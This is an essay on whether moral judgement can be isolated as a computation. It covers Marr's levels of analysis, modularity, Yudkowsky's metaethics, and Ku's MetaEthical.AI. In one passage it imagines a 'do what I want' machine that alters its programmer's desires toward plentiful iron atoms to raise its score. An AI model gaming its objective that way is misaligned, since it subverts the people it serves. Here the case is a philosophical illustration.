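# Can moral thinking be isolated as a computation within the mind?

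## What it would mean to isolate moral thinking as a computation

Moral thinking is how people judge acts right or wrong, blame or excuse one another, and revise those judgements when someone gives them a reason to. If the mind works by computing, as the leading school in cognitive science supposes, then it computes moral judgements too. Isolating that computation would mean separating it from the rest of thought, describing it by itself, and making it as definite as a calculation.

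Scholars disagree about whether moral thinking can be isolated as a computation. Some philosophers hold that moral words refer to a computation that human minds embody, and some writers have proposed ways to extract the part of a mind that weighs moral arguments, meaning any considerations offered to change a moral judgement or the standards behind it. Some cognitive scientists believe that humans have a moral faculty with its own rules, comparable to the faculty for grammar. Their opponents think that people settle moral questions with the same general-purpose mechanisms they use to learn what is valuable or work out what others intend. Other philosophers deny that moral understanding is codifiable, where "codifiable" means that it could be stated completely as rules that a person without moral sensitivity could apply.

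Part of the difficulty is that "isolate" can mean different things. It could mean finding where in the brain moral judgement happens, or writing down the rules it follows. A person can consistently accept a claim of one kind and reject a claim of the other. Telling such claims apart takes some vocabulary from cognitive science.

### Functions, algorithms and hardware

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking consists of operations on representations, which the brain carries out as a machine carries out a program. A representation is a state or symbol that stands for something, as the numeral 37 stands for a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that proponents mean this literally. They claim that the mind is a computing system that happens to be made of neurons instead of a laptop's silicon. Colombo (2026), in *Computational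 Theory of Mind*, calls this the main paradigm in cognitive science, but also a cluster of positions with no agreed formulation. In some versions, the mind manipulates language-like symbols by rule. Other versions model the mind as a network of simple units, loosely like neurons, that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Critics doubt that any version can account for common sense or consciousness, and some consider the whole view empty because even a bucket of water computes if computation is defined loosely enough.

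Even if the view is true, it matters what we mean by saying that a brain computes something. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to illustrate three levels at which we have to understand any information-processing device.

The top level describes what the register computes and why. The register computes addition, a function that pairs each input with one output, so that 3 and 4 give 7. It uses addition rather than, say, multiplication because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, that two piles cost the same whether they pay for them together or separately, and that returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition.

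The next level down is the algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that requires no ingenuity to follow, together with a way of writing the numbers. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum passes 9. The level below that is the hardware, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child who adds up the same bill on paper, working from right to left and carrying, may be using the register's algorithm on very different hardware. A clerk with an abacus computes the same function by different steps.

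Marr thought that his colleagues neglected the top level, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He also held that the three levels constrain each other only loosely. That second point does a lot of work in what follows. For moral judgement, the function would pair descriptions of what somebody did with verdicts; the slides of the University of Pennsylvania Law School's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017) draw it as a box with cases going in, "permissible" or "impermissible" coming out, and a question mark inside. Someone who found the right function would not thereby know the algorithm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person might calculate all the values and compare them, or pick whatever pays best on the likeliest outcome, or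 imagine a few outcomes and take the average. (Some philosophers of science, the same entry notes, dislike talk of independent levels and regard all three as simplified views of one mechanism. They can accept that a function leaves its algorithm open.)

### Competence and performance

The two shortcuts in that example will sometimes pick the wrong option. Is the person who uses them making errors in computing expected value, or correctly computing something else?

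The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the rules a person has in mind, from performance, what the person actually does. Performance also reflects tiredness, distraction and mistakes. A child who writes that 27 and 35 make 52 has most likely forgotten to carry, rather than followed different rules of arithmetic. A theory of competence is an idealisation that describes how a system would behave without its errors and limits. Marr saw Chomsky's distinction as roughly the same as his own between what a system computes and how. Mikhail (2007) applied both distinctions to moral judgement in *Universal moral grammar*.

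The distinction is harder to apply to moral judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Participants preferred the certain option three to one. When other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance of 600), the preference was almost exactly reversed. Anyone who blames performance for this reversal, on the ground that wording should make no difference to what is right, is already making a judgement about what people's moral standards contain. Moral judgement has no agreed equivalent of the theory of addition that we use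 to check sums.

### Modules and near-decomposable systems

People who call a mental capacity separate from the rest of the mind often mean that it is a module in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense, a system that specialises in one kind of input and is largely closed to information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor's 1983 book listed nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reviews. Modules also work fast (half a second or less) and start up whether the person wishes it or not, which is why a native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. A person has conscious access to their results but hardly any to the steps in between. Modules have their own circuitry in the brain, characteristic ways of breaking down, and a typical course of development in childhood. A system can count as a module without having every mark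 to the full.

The most important feature of a module is encapsulation, which means that the module cannot draw on everything the person believes. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. After measuring the lines, a person believes they are equal but still sees them as unequal.

A moral module in this strict sense would, for example, produce the verdict "wrong" when one person struck another, and would keep producing it after the onlooker learned that the two were rehearsing a play. Perhaps some moral reactions work this way. Weighing moral arguments does not seem to, because almost any fact may bear on a case, and Fodor himself doubted that the central processes of forming beliefs and making decisions were modular at all. Later writers loosened the definition. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who thinks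 the mind consists entirely of modules, allows a module to use some outside information, but not all of it. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, require only that a system specialise in a function. "Moral judgement is modular" can therefore be a bold claim or a very weak one, depending on who makes it.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon offered a more flexible idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact much more with one another than with components in other parts. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles in any one room are at nearly the same temperature,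 while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

In any such system, each part behaves almost as if the others were absent over a short period, and over a long period it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so an observer needs only one thermometer per room. Simon also describes this mathematically, using a table of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When the cubicles are grouped by room, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small quantity, epsilon. The investigator chooses how small epsilon has to be, so near-decomposability is a matter of degree.

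Simon defined parts by how strongly they interact rather than by where they are. He noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over great distances, so on his definition a single part of the mind could stretch across the whole brain. He also argued that evolved things tend to have this structure. In his example, two watchmakers make watches with a thousand parts each. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts. The other works without them, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. If there is a one in a hundred chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch.

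That is some reason to expect minds to have parts, but not to expect moral thinking to be one of them. Simon says the economy is nearly decomposable because most prices depend heavily on only a few others, but he makes an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the other subsystems. Moral thinking might likewise have strong links to most of the mind, and so not be a separate part.

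### Three senses of "isolable"

Moral thinking can be isolated if it can be separated from the rest of the mind, and "separated" could mean at least three things.

Moral thinking could be a *separate mechanism*, with a distinct part of the brain that does this work and little else. This is a demanding standard, close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong localisation. Neuroscientists once thought the fusiform face area served only face perception, but then found it was also active when people looked at cars and birds.

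Moral thinking could instead be a *separate process*, meaning a distinct procedure with few and definite links to other procedures, wherever in the brain it runs. Simon's idea applies directly here. With moral judgement, the links probably run in both directions. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments, told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring at all about its effect on the environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. One plausible explanation is that people sometimes judge the morality of an act first, and that this judgement influences their view of the intention. Most philosophers had assumed the opposite order. Moral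 thinking could still be a separate process if it had a few links like this one, but not if it had hundreds and there were no way to list them.

The weakest claim is that moral thinking has a *separate description*, meaning that someone could separately specify what it computes, even if no part of the mind performs only that computation. This claim concerns the function being computed, which is the top of Marr's three levels, and leaves open both the algorithm and the hardware.

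### The payroll program

A firm, for example, has to deduct tax from its employees' pay. The first 1,000 of monthly pay is tax-free, the next 3,000 is taxed at 20%, and anything above that is taxed at 40%. An employee who earns 4,000 in wages and a 1,000 bonus in a month owes 600 plus 400 in tax and takes home 4,000.

In one version of the firm's payroll program, the tax rules sit in a single file. The rest of the program sends this file a figure for monthly pay and gets back the tax due. Another version, which programmers have patched over twenty years, has no such file. Its wages routine uses hourly rates already reduced by a fifth. Its bonus routine subtracts a fifth of the bonus, plus another fifth of any part that takes total pay above 4,000. Just before printing, a line of code adds back a fifth of the first 1,000. Our employee gets 3,200 in wages, 600 in bonus and 200 from that line,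 which comes to 4,000 again. The two programs print the same take-home pay for everybody, but no step in the patched one calculates the tax.

Both programs have a separate description of their tax rules. An accountant with only the pay records could work out the three bands, write them down and predict every future payslip from either program. Only the program with the tax file has a separate process for tax. Deleting that file and the line that calls it would make the firm pay everyone in full, without changing anything else. Deleting whole routines from the patched program can't do this, because the same lines deduct tax and calculate wages and bonuses. To raise the basic rate, a programmer edits one number in the program with the tax file but has to search through three routines in the patched one.

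Neither program gives tax a separate mechanism, since each runs on a processor that also handles the firm's stock and post. The firm could buy a small computer just for the tax file. Tax would then have its own hardware, but the process would have almost no independence if that computer had to query every other system in the firm at every step.

The patched program shows that someone can state rules that describe a system's behaviour even if no part of the system applies them. Brains may well be similar, particularly if they learn like the networks mentioned earlier, where many connections contribute to many tasks at once. Failing to find a moral region or a moral process in the brain therefore would not show that moral judgement lacks statable rules.

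A description of moral judgement may take a person's beliefs about who did what, and why, as given, just as the accountant's page mentions monthly pay without explaining how to count hours. So moral verdicts can depend on other beliefs and still be described separately. But a separate description may not exist. Suppose the firm had no program, only a clerk who deducted what seemed fair to him, considering each employee's debts, children and manner of asking. He might be consistent and even wise, but the shortest full description of his tax rules might still be a description of the clerk. A complete list of his past deductions would not help, since people want a description that can guide them in the next case. Those who deny that moral understanding can be codified think a good moral judge is more like this clerk than like either program.

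### Why people have wanted the separation

Mikhail's reason for isolating moral thinking is scientific. He wants to explain moral judgement as linguists explain judgements of grammar, by finding rules from which a person's considered verdicts follow. A separate description of moral thinking would provide much of that explanation, although he also assumes a modular mind and so commits himself to more than a separate description. Philosophers of language and ethics have a different reason. If "right" refers to whatever a certain computation would approve, there must be a definite computation to determine what the word refers to, but it need not be in any particular part of the brain.

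The most ambitious hope is to give a person's moral standards to another reasoner, who would apply them without that person's errors. A separate description could be enough for this if someone had a way to discover it and a defensible way to distinguish competence from performance. Without that distinction, the errors would be passed on with the standards. Finding the standards in the brain and copying them directly would also require a separate process. Some people would like the standards in the form of a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option has the higher expected number. But decision theorists have proved that only preferences that meet certain conditions fit such a function, and even a clear set of rules can fail to meet them.

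## The view that morality is a computation the mind embodies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, holds that the word "right" refers to a particular computation, which human minds carry out but cannot inspect. He set out this view in a series of blog posts in 2008 and returned to it in 2012. He wanted to know what it would take to build a machine that does what is right, but most of his argument concerns ordinary moral thought. The argument belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

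### What "right" refers to

*The Meaning of Right* (2008) begins with a child on a railway track. If it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine that marks every situation in which the child lives, then marks whatever leads to a marked situation, and so on back to an action it can take. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living".

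He argues that in a human being, something far larger takes the place of the child's survival. It covers whether everyone survives, whether people are happy and control their own lives, whether the outcome is just, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind about any of this. Nobody could write it all down, partly because it is so large and partly because people use it without seeing how it works.

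Yudkowsky still thinks rightness is real. Suppose people's brains automatically tagged every group of objects with the remainder from dividing the group's size by five. People who couldn't count would see that a group of 17 looked the same as a group of 2. They would be mistaken to think this look was a physical attribute like electric charge. But the remainder really is 2, and anyone who called it 3 would be wrong. He thinks rightness is a property of this kind with a much more complicated rule.

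The rule takes only a situation as its input. "Sexy" can work differently, because we often need to know who is admiring whom. If "right" worked that way, we would have to know a person's current standards before we could say what was right for them. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines a pill that would make him want to kill people. He says killing would still be wrong after he took it, because when he says "right" today, he means the rule he has today. The pill would only stop him from acting on that rule.

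### Pebbles, calculators and wires

People sometimes reach new moral conclusions without learning any new facts. Yudkowsky imagines someone who sees a slave being whipped and thinks little of it, then goes home, imagines being the slave, and decides that slavery is wrong. People can also reach new conclusions in arithmetic from information they already have. Someone who has counted 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other can work out that it contains 1,957 pebbles without counting the rest.

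People who work out the same multiplication separately will get the same answer, and so will calculators that use different methods. We can predict this agreement because they are all working on the same question. Yudkowsky says that people who think separately about a moral question also agree more often than chance would predict, although we tend to remember the disagreements. He gives no figures, and he concedes that sharing a feature with multiplication doesn't make morality a kind of multiplication. Similar upbringings would also produce a good deal of agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that everyone is asking the same question.

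Moral thinking can also go wrong, and Yudkowsky finds this more puzzling than it looks. A calculator hit by a cosmic ray might show 1,959 for 19 times 103. Every particle in it has obeyed the laws of physics, so the mistake only appears when we compare the display with the idealised question "What is 19 times 103?" No single device can serve as the standard. If each of a hundred calculators has a one in ten chance of error, the majority answer is excellent evidence of the product, but the product does not depend on what most of them show. On this view, people who regret what they did as teenagers are also comparing their old judgement with an idealised question.

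Other moral questions depend on how the world is. Whether to cut the red wire or the green one depends on how somebody built the bomb, but neither wire is labeled as the one that should be cut. Yudkowsky concludes that we must be applying a rule that takes the state of the world as input and determines which wire to cut. We may know the rule but not the input, like someone who needs the total number of pebbles in six equal rows but has counted only part of one row. She can tell that the total is even without knowing the exact number.

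Suppose Bob says to cut the blue wire and Sally says to cut the brown one. If they are following the same rule, one of them may have misapplied it or misunderstood the wiring. But they may be following different rules under the same name, in which case they only seem to disagree.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought that Yudkowsky's account left no room for real disagreement. In his example, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's statement is true whenever his own norms prohibit abortion, and they do, Sally has nothing to dispute. Yudkowsky replies that Bob may not know what his norms imply. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or a confused idea of consciousness may have shaped his idea of a person. His religious upbringing may still influence his judgement even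 though he no longer thinks it should. Sally can then tell him that he has made a mistake about a standard they share. This works only if their standards are similar enough to settle the case, and Yudkowsky thinks that two human beings should presume they are until they have good reason not to.

### The two calculators

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, summarized this as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using an example about artificial intelligence.

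A programmer builds a machine on the principle "Do what I want". The machine scores one point for each unit of anything he weakly wants and two for each unit of anything he strongly wants. If he weakly wants something scarce, the machine can score more by altering him to strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. We would not call this a good future, although the programmer gets exactly what he wants. So we can't be judging futures by whether the people in them get what they want.

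Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one is meant to compute 2 + 3, and the other is meant to compute what it will itself display. Only the first can make a mistake, because whatever the second displays, whether 5 or 900, is correct. A person wondering what to do resembles the first calculator. If her question were "What will I decide to do?", any decision would become right as soon as she made it.

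Ord's summary avoids the simplest version of this problem because it allows that a badly informed person can decide wrongly. But the problem returns if the person herself changes. After taking the murder pill, she might try to kill even with full information, and Ord's wording would then imply that she should. Yudkowsky says instead that "I should X" means that X answers a very long question about how to keep one's people safe, how everybody could have more fun and more say in their own lives, and much else. The question isn't about her wants, although they explain why she asks it.

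Yudkowsky thinks a person's morality can change even though the computation is fixed, and he treats the rejection of slavery as moral progress. On his view, the fixed computation includes the ways in which it may revise itself. It is somewhat like a constitution with an amendment clause. Legislators who follow the clause can change any article, including the clause itself, and the new text gets its authority from the old one. Someone who breaks into the archive and alters the document has not amended the constitution. A good argument against slavery would be like an amendment, and the pill would be like the break-in. What counts as a good argument depends on where the person starts, although arguments can change that too.

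Ord was closer to Yudkowsky's position than the rejection suggests. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky calls his present values an approximation to those he would have after hearing every argument, so far as the idea is coherent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* later restates the view, equating what is right with the result of giving a person's present mind more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of itself. If Ord had specified that he meant the person's present mind, not the one she would have after taking a pill, his summary would have passed the pill test. Yudkowsky would still object that an act isn't right *because* an informed person would attempt it.

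### Similar theories in philosophy

Philosophers had already developed theories, now often called ideal-adviser theories, that explain what is good or right in terms of what an improved mind would want or approve. Roderick Firth held that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and has no stake in the outcome. For Peter Railton, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. Michael Smith holds that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do, and he expects fully rational people to converge in what they want.

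Yudkowsky also treats a better-informed mind as a guide to what is right. But he starts with particular human minds, unlike Firth, and he doesn't expect every possible rational mind to converge. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares ideal adviser theories with his proposal for machines. The article prompted discussion of another difference, which is that adviser theories usually try to say what goodness is, while his proposal is a way of finding out what is good.

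Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's moral functionalism also resembles Yudkowsky's view, in that both allow somebody to use a moral word well without being able to define it. Jackson and Pettit define moral words by their place in a network of widely accepted claims about morality. One such claim is that people who believe an act is right tend to have some motivation to do it. "Right" refers to whatever property best fits the word's place in the network once people have improved the network through debate. Jackson and Pettit therefore look for the definition in what speakers jointly accept about morality, whereas Yudkowsky looks for it in the computation behind each speaker's judgements.

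### How separate the computation must be

Yudkowsky's view requires that moral thinking can be described separately, but not that it has a separate mechanism or is a separate process. He writes at one point as if some part of the brain computed rightness, but his argument doesn't depend on that. One of his early readers gave the example of a program that prints the natural numbers by repeatedly adding 1. The program prints every prime along the way, and we can say exactly which numbers are prime, but no part of the program is dedicated to producing primes.

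Yudkowsky may not even be able to describe the moral function separately from the rest of the person. His function includes the arguments that would sway a person, and what sways people depends on what they remember, can imagine and believe about almost everything else. A full specification might therefore have to describe the whole person, as it did for the clerk who deducted whatever tax seemed fair. Yudkowsky could shorten the list by excluding influences that the person would not endorse as good arguments, but he would then also have to describe the person's standard for a good argument.

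He also assumes there is a fact about which computation a brain performs, which his critics dispute. The writer Wei Dai has asked whether people would end up with the same morality if they heard the arguments in a different order.

### Whether the claim is empty

Several of Yudkowsky's readers complained that calling morality a computation told them nothing, because if the computational theory of mind is true, choosing a sandwich is a computation too. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) also objected, writing in *LessWrong on morality and logic* that no serious philosopher would use formal algorithms to think about informal ethical reasoning. When a reader answered that an algorithm is just a step-by-step procedure for reaching a conclusion, he replied that the word then only adds "a patina of pseudo-rigor".

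This seems fair as a criticism of Yudkowsky's psychology. He does not say which computation it is, beyond listing examples, and his account predicts no verdict that we couldn't have guessed from our own moral sense.

Yudkowsky's main claim is about what "right" refers to, and others disagree with him. Someone who thinks that "right" means "what I want" must accept that a pill that made them want to kill would make killing right. Someone who thinks that moral statements merely express feelings has to explain how a person could discover, just by thinking, that she had been mistaken. Philosophers who hold that view have tried to explain this, but Yudkowsky can explain it more easily. His claim has content because it would be false if no stable function lay behind people's moral judgements, which is a serious possibility. Calling morality a "computation" does not show that the claim is true.

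Pigliucci also distrusted the word "computation" because algorithms have limits even in mathematics, where no computer program can produce all the truths of number theory and no falsehoods. If moral questions were like that, each might have a definite answer although no procedure could find all the answers. "Function" would then be the right word for morality, since "computation" would wrongly imply that a procedure could find them all. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has the computing power to search all the arguments that might persuade them, but the limit Pigliucci describes would remain however much computing power they had.

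### The murderer who shares none of our standards

Ord asked for something more exact than analogies, namely a biconditional (an "if and only if" statement) linking a person's judgement about what somebody else should do to facts about the natural world. He thought that without one, readers might admire the posts but could not apply the theory to new cases or argue against it properly. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't sure what Ord wanted, and that he distrusted putting ideas in mathematical form without justification.

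Another reader suggested that when X judges that Y should do something, X is judging that the action solves a particular problem, which is determined by the machinery that X and Y both use to judge what is desirable.

Ord replied with the case of a psychopathic murderer who will never accept that he shouldn't kill, whatever anyone tells him. We can judge that he should not kill while knowing that he doesn't share our standards. But under the suggested formula, our judgement includes the claim that he does. Ord also asked how the items on Yudkowsky's list combine. If saying "no" to someone means slightly less fun for you and slightly more for others, you can't decide whether to say it just from a list of questions about fun and control.

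The murderer is a bigger problem for the reader's formula than for Yudkowsky's function, which doesn't depend on the standards of the person being judged. In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), three people find a pie that belongs to nobody, and one of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair, whatever Zaire thinks. If "fair" meant "what everyone thinks is fair", the definition would be circular, because it would not tell anyone what to think about.

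A better biconditional would therefore leave out Y's mind: X's judgement that Y should do something is true if and only if the function fixed by X's actual mind favours Y's doing it. So the murderer should not kill, even though he is indifferent.

Ord had already noticed a drawback of this version in his own summary. If two judges embody different functions, one can truly say that the murderer should stop while the other truly says that he need not. They would not be contradicting each other, because each would mean something different by "should". The murderer would not be contradicting us either when he said that killing was fine, though most people would think that he was.

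Yudkowsky expects this to happen rarely among humans. He suggests that even a psychopath would share our standards if, with full information, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. He would reserve the verdict of "no common standard" for imaginary minds, such as a machine that wants only to make paperclips. He may be right about most people, but that is a factual claim about human psychology, and the posts contain little evidence for it. He also doesn't really answer Ord's question about how the items combine. He says that any one consideration can be outweighed by others, and that nobody can write the whole function down.

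### Why a brain's output should count

If somebody did write down a woman's moral function, she could still ask why she should follow it. Evolution and upbringing put it in her head, and neither is a moral authority. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued more generally that whatever natural property we identify with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. He concluded that the property and goodness can't be the same.

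Yudkowsky expects the question to feel open even if he is right. People cannot inspect the moral function their own minds embody, so a written version would look unfamiliar to them. Similarly, a person can understand a long sum and a number without seeing that they are equal.

Yudkowsky agrees that a brain has no authority simply by being a brain. It determines which question a person is asking, but not the answer. Arbital compares this to counting the grains of sand on a beach, where the brain supplies the idea of counting but doesn't affect how many grains there are. Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people should always obey their intuitions. In his example, a man condemns interracial marriage because it disgusts him. Others can answer this intuition with an argument, such as that the marriage harms nobody if both partners consent. People can examine any of their standards in this way,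 but only by using their other standards.

Someone might suspect that *all* our standards are mistaken. Yudkowsky would ask this sceptic how she knows that morality doesn't consist entirely of doing whatever Emperor Ming says. If she rejects that idea, she is relying on some notion of what morality is. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he gives a similar answer to people who wonder whether saving lives is *really* better than making paperclips. They must have some standard of "better" in mind, and saving lives is better by that standard. The paperclip machine applies a different standard, so it isn't giving a rival answer to their question.

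Pigliucci thinks Yudkowsky assumed what he needed to prove. Nobody can use logic to rank life above paperclips without axioms, and Pigliucci thinks these come from the biology of social animals with certain needs. He therefore rejects Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logic "all the way down".

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions. Biology may explain why humans have this function and not another, even if it doesn't make the function's outputs correct. Similarly, the history of trade may explain why people learned to multiply, but it doesn't explain why 19 times 103 is 1,957. Pigliucci is right, though, that logic alone does not single out the human function. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would persuade the paperclip machine, and that the machine may have made no error in reasoning.

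Anyone who believes that morality must have a claim on every rational being will find this unsatisfactory, and Yudkowsky's only further reply is that no theory could do better. His view also implies that Bob's starting point, which determines what counts as a good argument for him, cannot be mistaken as a whole, because Bob has no other standard that it could fail to meet. He can still be wrong about abortion, about what his principles imply, and even about what his principles are.

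## Proposals to extract the part of the mind that weighs moral arguments

Yudkowsky explained that he didn't derive his moral arguments from axioms but appealed to implicit reasons for acting, which he hoped his readers shared. He maintained that these reasons still had an "effective" description, meaning one that somebody could apply without relying on their own moral feelings. In 2012, Wei Dai counted four ingredients in this account: moral arguments, implicit reasons, effective descriptions of those reasons, and a utility function. He asked Yudkowsky for the type of each one in the programming sense, as when the tax file of a payroll program takes in one number and returns another. He also asked for the "controlling algorithm" that starts from arguments and implicit reasons and ends with a utility function.

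Dai wondered whether he was asking too much, since decision theory, the study of rational choice, also has gaps. But decision theorists at least know what kind of input each missing piece takes and what it should output, so they have some reason to expect the whole theory to work once someone fills the gaps. They can also hope that the right theory is simple, which helps them search for it. People looking for an exact account of morality can't rely on that hope, because human values may well be complicated.

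Because Yudkowsky's claim didn't specify types or an algorithm, Dai saw two ways to read it. It could mean that our moral thinking follows some algorithm, which is true of all thinking under the computational theory of mind. Or it could mean that our reasons amount to undiscovered axioms that form a consistent system, but nobody knew enough to assert that. Another reader pointed out that the Pythagoreans reasoned carelessly about numbers and split into camps over irrational ones, yet Euclid was still able to make the subject precise. Dai didn't deny that the same might happen to morality, but he said that nobody knew how to do it yet and that it might be impossible.

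### A program for an infinitely powerful computer

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has come closer than most to supplying what Dai wanted. Her project, MetaEthical.AI, is meant to define a goal for an artificial intelligence, but she also regards it as ordinary philosophy in an exact notation. She first wrote the theory in setlX, a little-known programming language close to set theory, and then outlined it in English in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019).

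The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, records which events influence which others, so one can work out what would have happened if something had been different.

The program first has to find out what a brain is deciding. It searches through possible decision algorithms, which describe the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of firing cells. A candidate must match the brain's causal structure. This means that, from any starting state, letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its new state into beliefs and preferences must give the same result as translating first and then running the candidate algorithm for one step.

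Ku then ranks the candidates. She prefers an algorithm that accounts for much of the brain's behaviour with a short description. She also wants to interpret the brain charitably, by attributing beliefs that fit together and choices that serve the person's aims. If a man keeps walking to an empty fridge, it is more charitable to suppose that he forgot it was empty than that he enjoys looking at empty shelves.

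Some of the preferences that the program finds will be about what to do, and others will be about what to value or how to make decisions. Ku calls the second kind higher-order, and it is the closest thing in her theory to the part of a mind that weighs moral arguments. She wants to know what a person would value if they satisfied their higher-order preferences better than they do now, and if nothing else had interfered with their values.

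To find out, the program simulates every way the person's life and thought could go from here. It weights each one according to how likely it is, how well her decisions in it about what to value satisfy her own criteria, and how free it is of unrelated changes to her values.

Suppose Anna eats meat and decides what to value partly by imagining herself in the place of everyone affected. In the most likely continuation (50%), new friends mock her qualms about animals and she drops them to fit in. In the second (20%), she visits a slaughterhouse, imagines being one of the animals, and gives up meat. In the third (30%), nothing much happens. We might score the first continuation 0.2 for satisfying her criteria and 0.3 for freedom from interference, the second 0.9 for both, and the third 0.5 and 1. If we simply multiply each continuation's probability by its two scores, we get 0.03, 0.162 and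 0.15. The most likely continuation then has only about 9% of the total weight, and the one in which she gives up meat has 47%.

Each continuation has its own utility function. Ku combines these into a single utility function for Anna using a social welfare function, a rule that turns many sets of preferences into one. Ku then uses a social welfare function again to combine different people's preferences. Before this second step, she restates everyone's preferences in terms of the things they refer to in the world, because two people who both want "my sister" to be happy may want different women to be happy.

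One reader noticed a gap in the last step. Ku's rule ranked outcomes, but a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether to take the middle outcome or a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and said she would have to rank gambles too.

Another reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knew how to carry out, such as the one that maps each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku asked for an example. As far as she knew, the only uncomputable part of her code was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. The rest was computable in principle, though extremely slow. She had also written automated tests for about 42% of her procedures, mostly the easier ones. Verbal theories usually can't be tested this much. But the tests can only show that a procedure does what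 Ku intended, and most philosophers would dispute what she intended it to do.

Ku's scheme gives Dai types and a controlling algorithm. It takes a brain as input and derives a decision algorithm, then a utility function, and finally a ranking for everybody. Moral arguments, though, are just events that happen to people in some of the continuations, and they matter if the person's criteria respond to them. Ku is officially neutral about what those criteria are, but unofficially she suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they fit together. Ku has said where the weighing of arguments belongs in the system and what it should produce, but she leaves the program to determine how humans actually do it.

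The criteria also cover more than morality. Anna might use them to decide whether to care about animals, but also whether to keep caring about her career. If Ku's method works, it identifies how a person reflects on values of every kind. Someone who wanted only the moral values would need another way to separate them from the rest.

### Why Ku stopped trying to take the criteria out

Ku originally tried to extract a person's criteria from the brain and operate on them without the rest of the person. By late 2019, she had come to think that the brain was "sufficiently messy that we can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them".

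Ku's first plan required moral reflection, or reflection on values generally, to be a separate process. If Anna's criteria had few, definite links to the rest of her mind, a program could give them new facts and arguments and record the results. But if they depend on her memory, imagination and moods, the extracted part would do nothing useful, like three lines copied out of the patched payroll program. An analyst who wants to know how that program would tax a new employee has to run all of it, and Ku's revised method likewise runs a person's whole mind.

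Ku gave up less than it might seem, because a program that scores continuations by how well they satisfy Anna's criteria still needs a description of those criteria. It must therefore be possible to describe them separately, even if nobody can run them separately. Ku also did not prove that the brain is too messy for her first plan. She reported a judgement after years of work on the problem, which is some evidence about how hard extraction is but weaker evidence about how brains are organised.

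The new method introduced the risk that a simulated person would change in many ways unrelated to her standards, until the program was in effect consulting someone else. Ku therefore penalises unrelated changes. She calls their absence "agential identity", by analogy with personal identity.

### Consulting the whole person

Other writers did not try to extract part of the mind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, though in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in this sense.

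To answer most questions, we have to imagine a Fred who differs more from the actual one. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer, and we want to know how he would design an artificial intelligence. He would need years of education first, and versions of him with slightly different histories would probably produce different designs. Still, Fred as he is now wouldn't want a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

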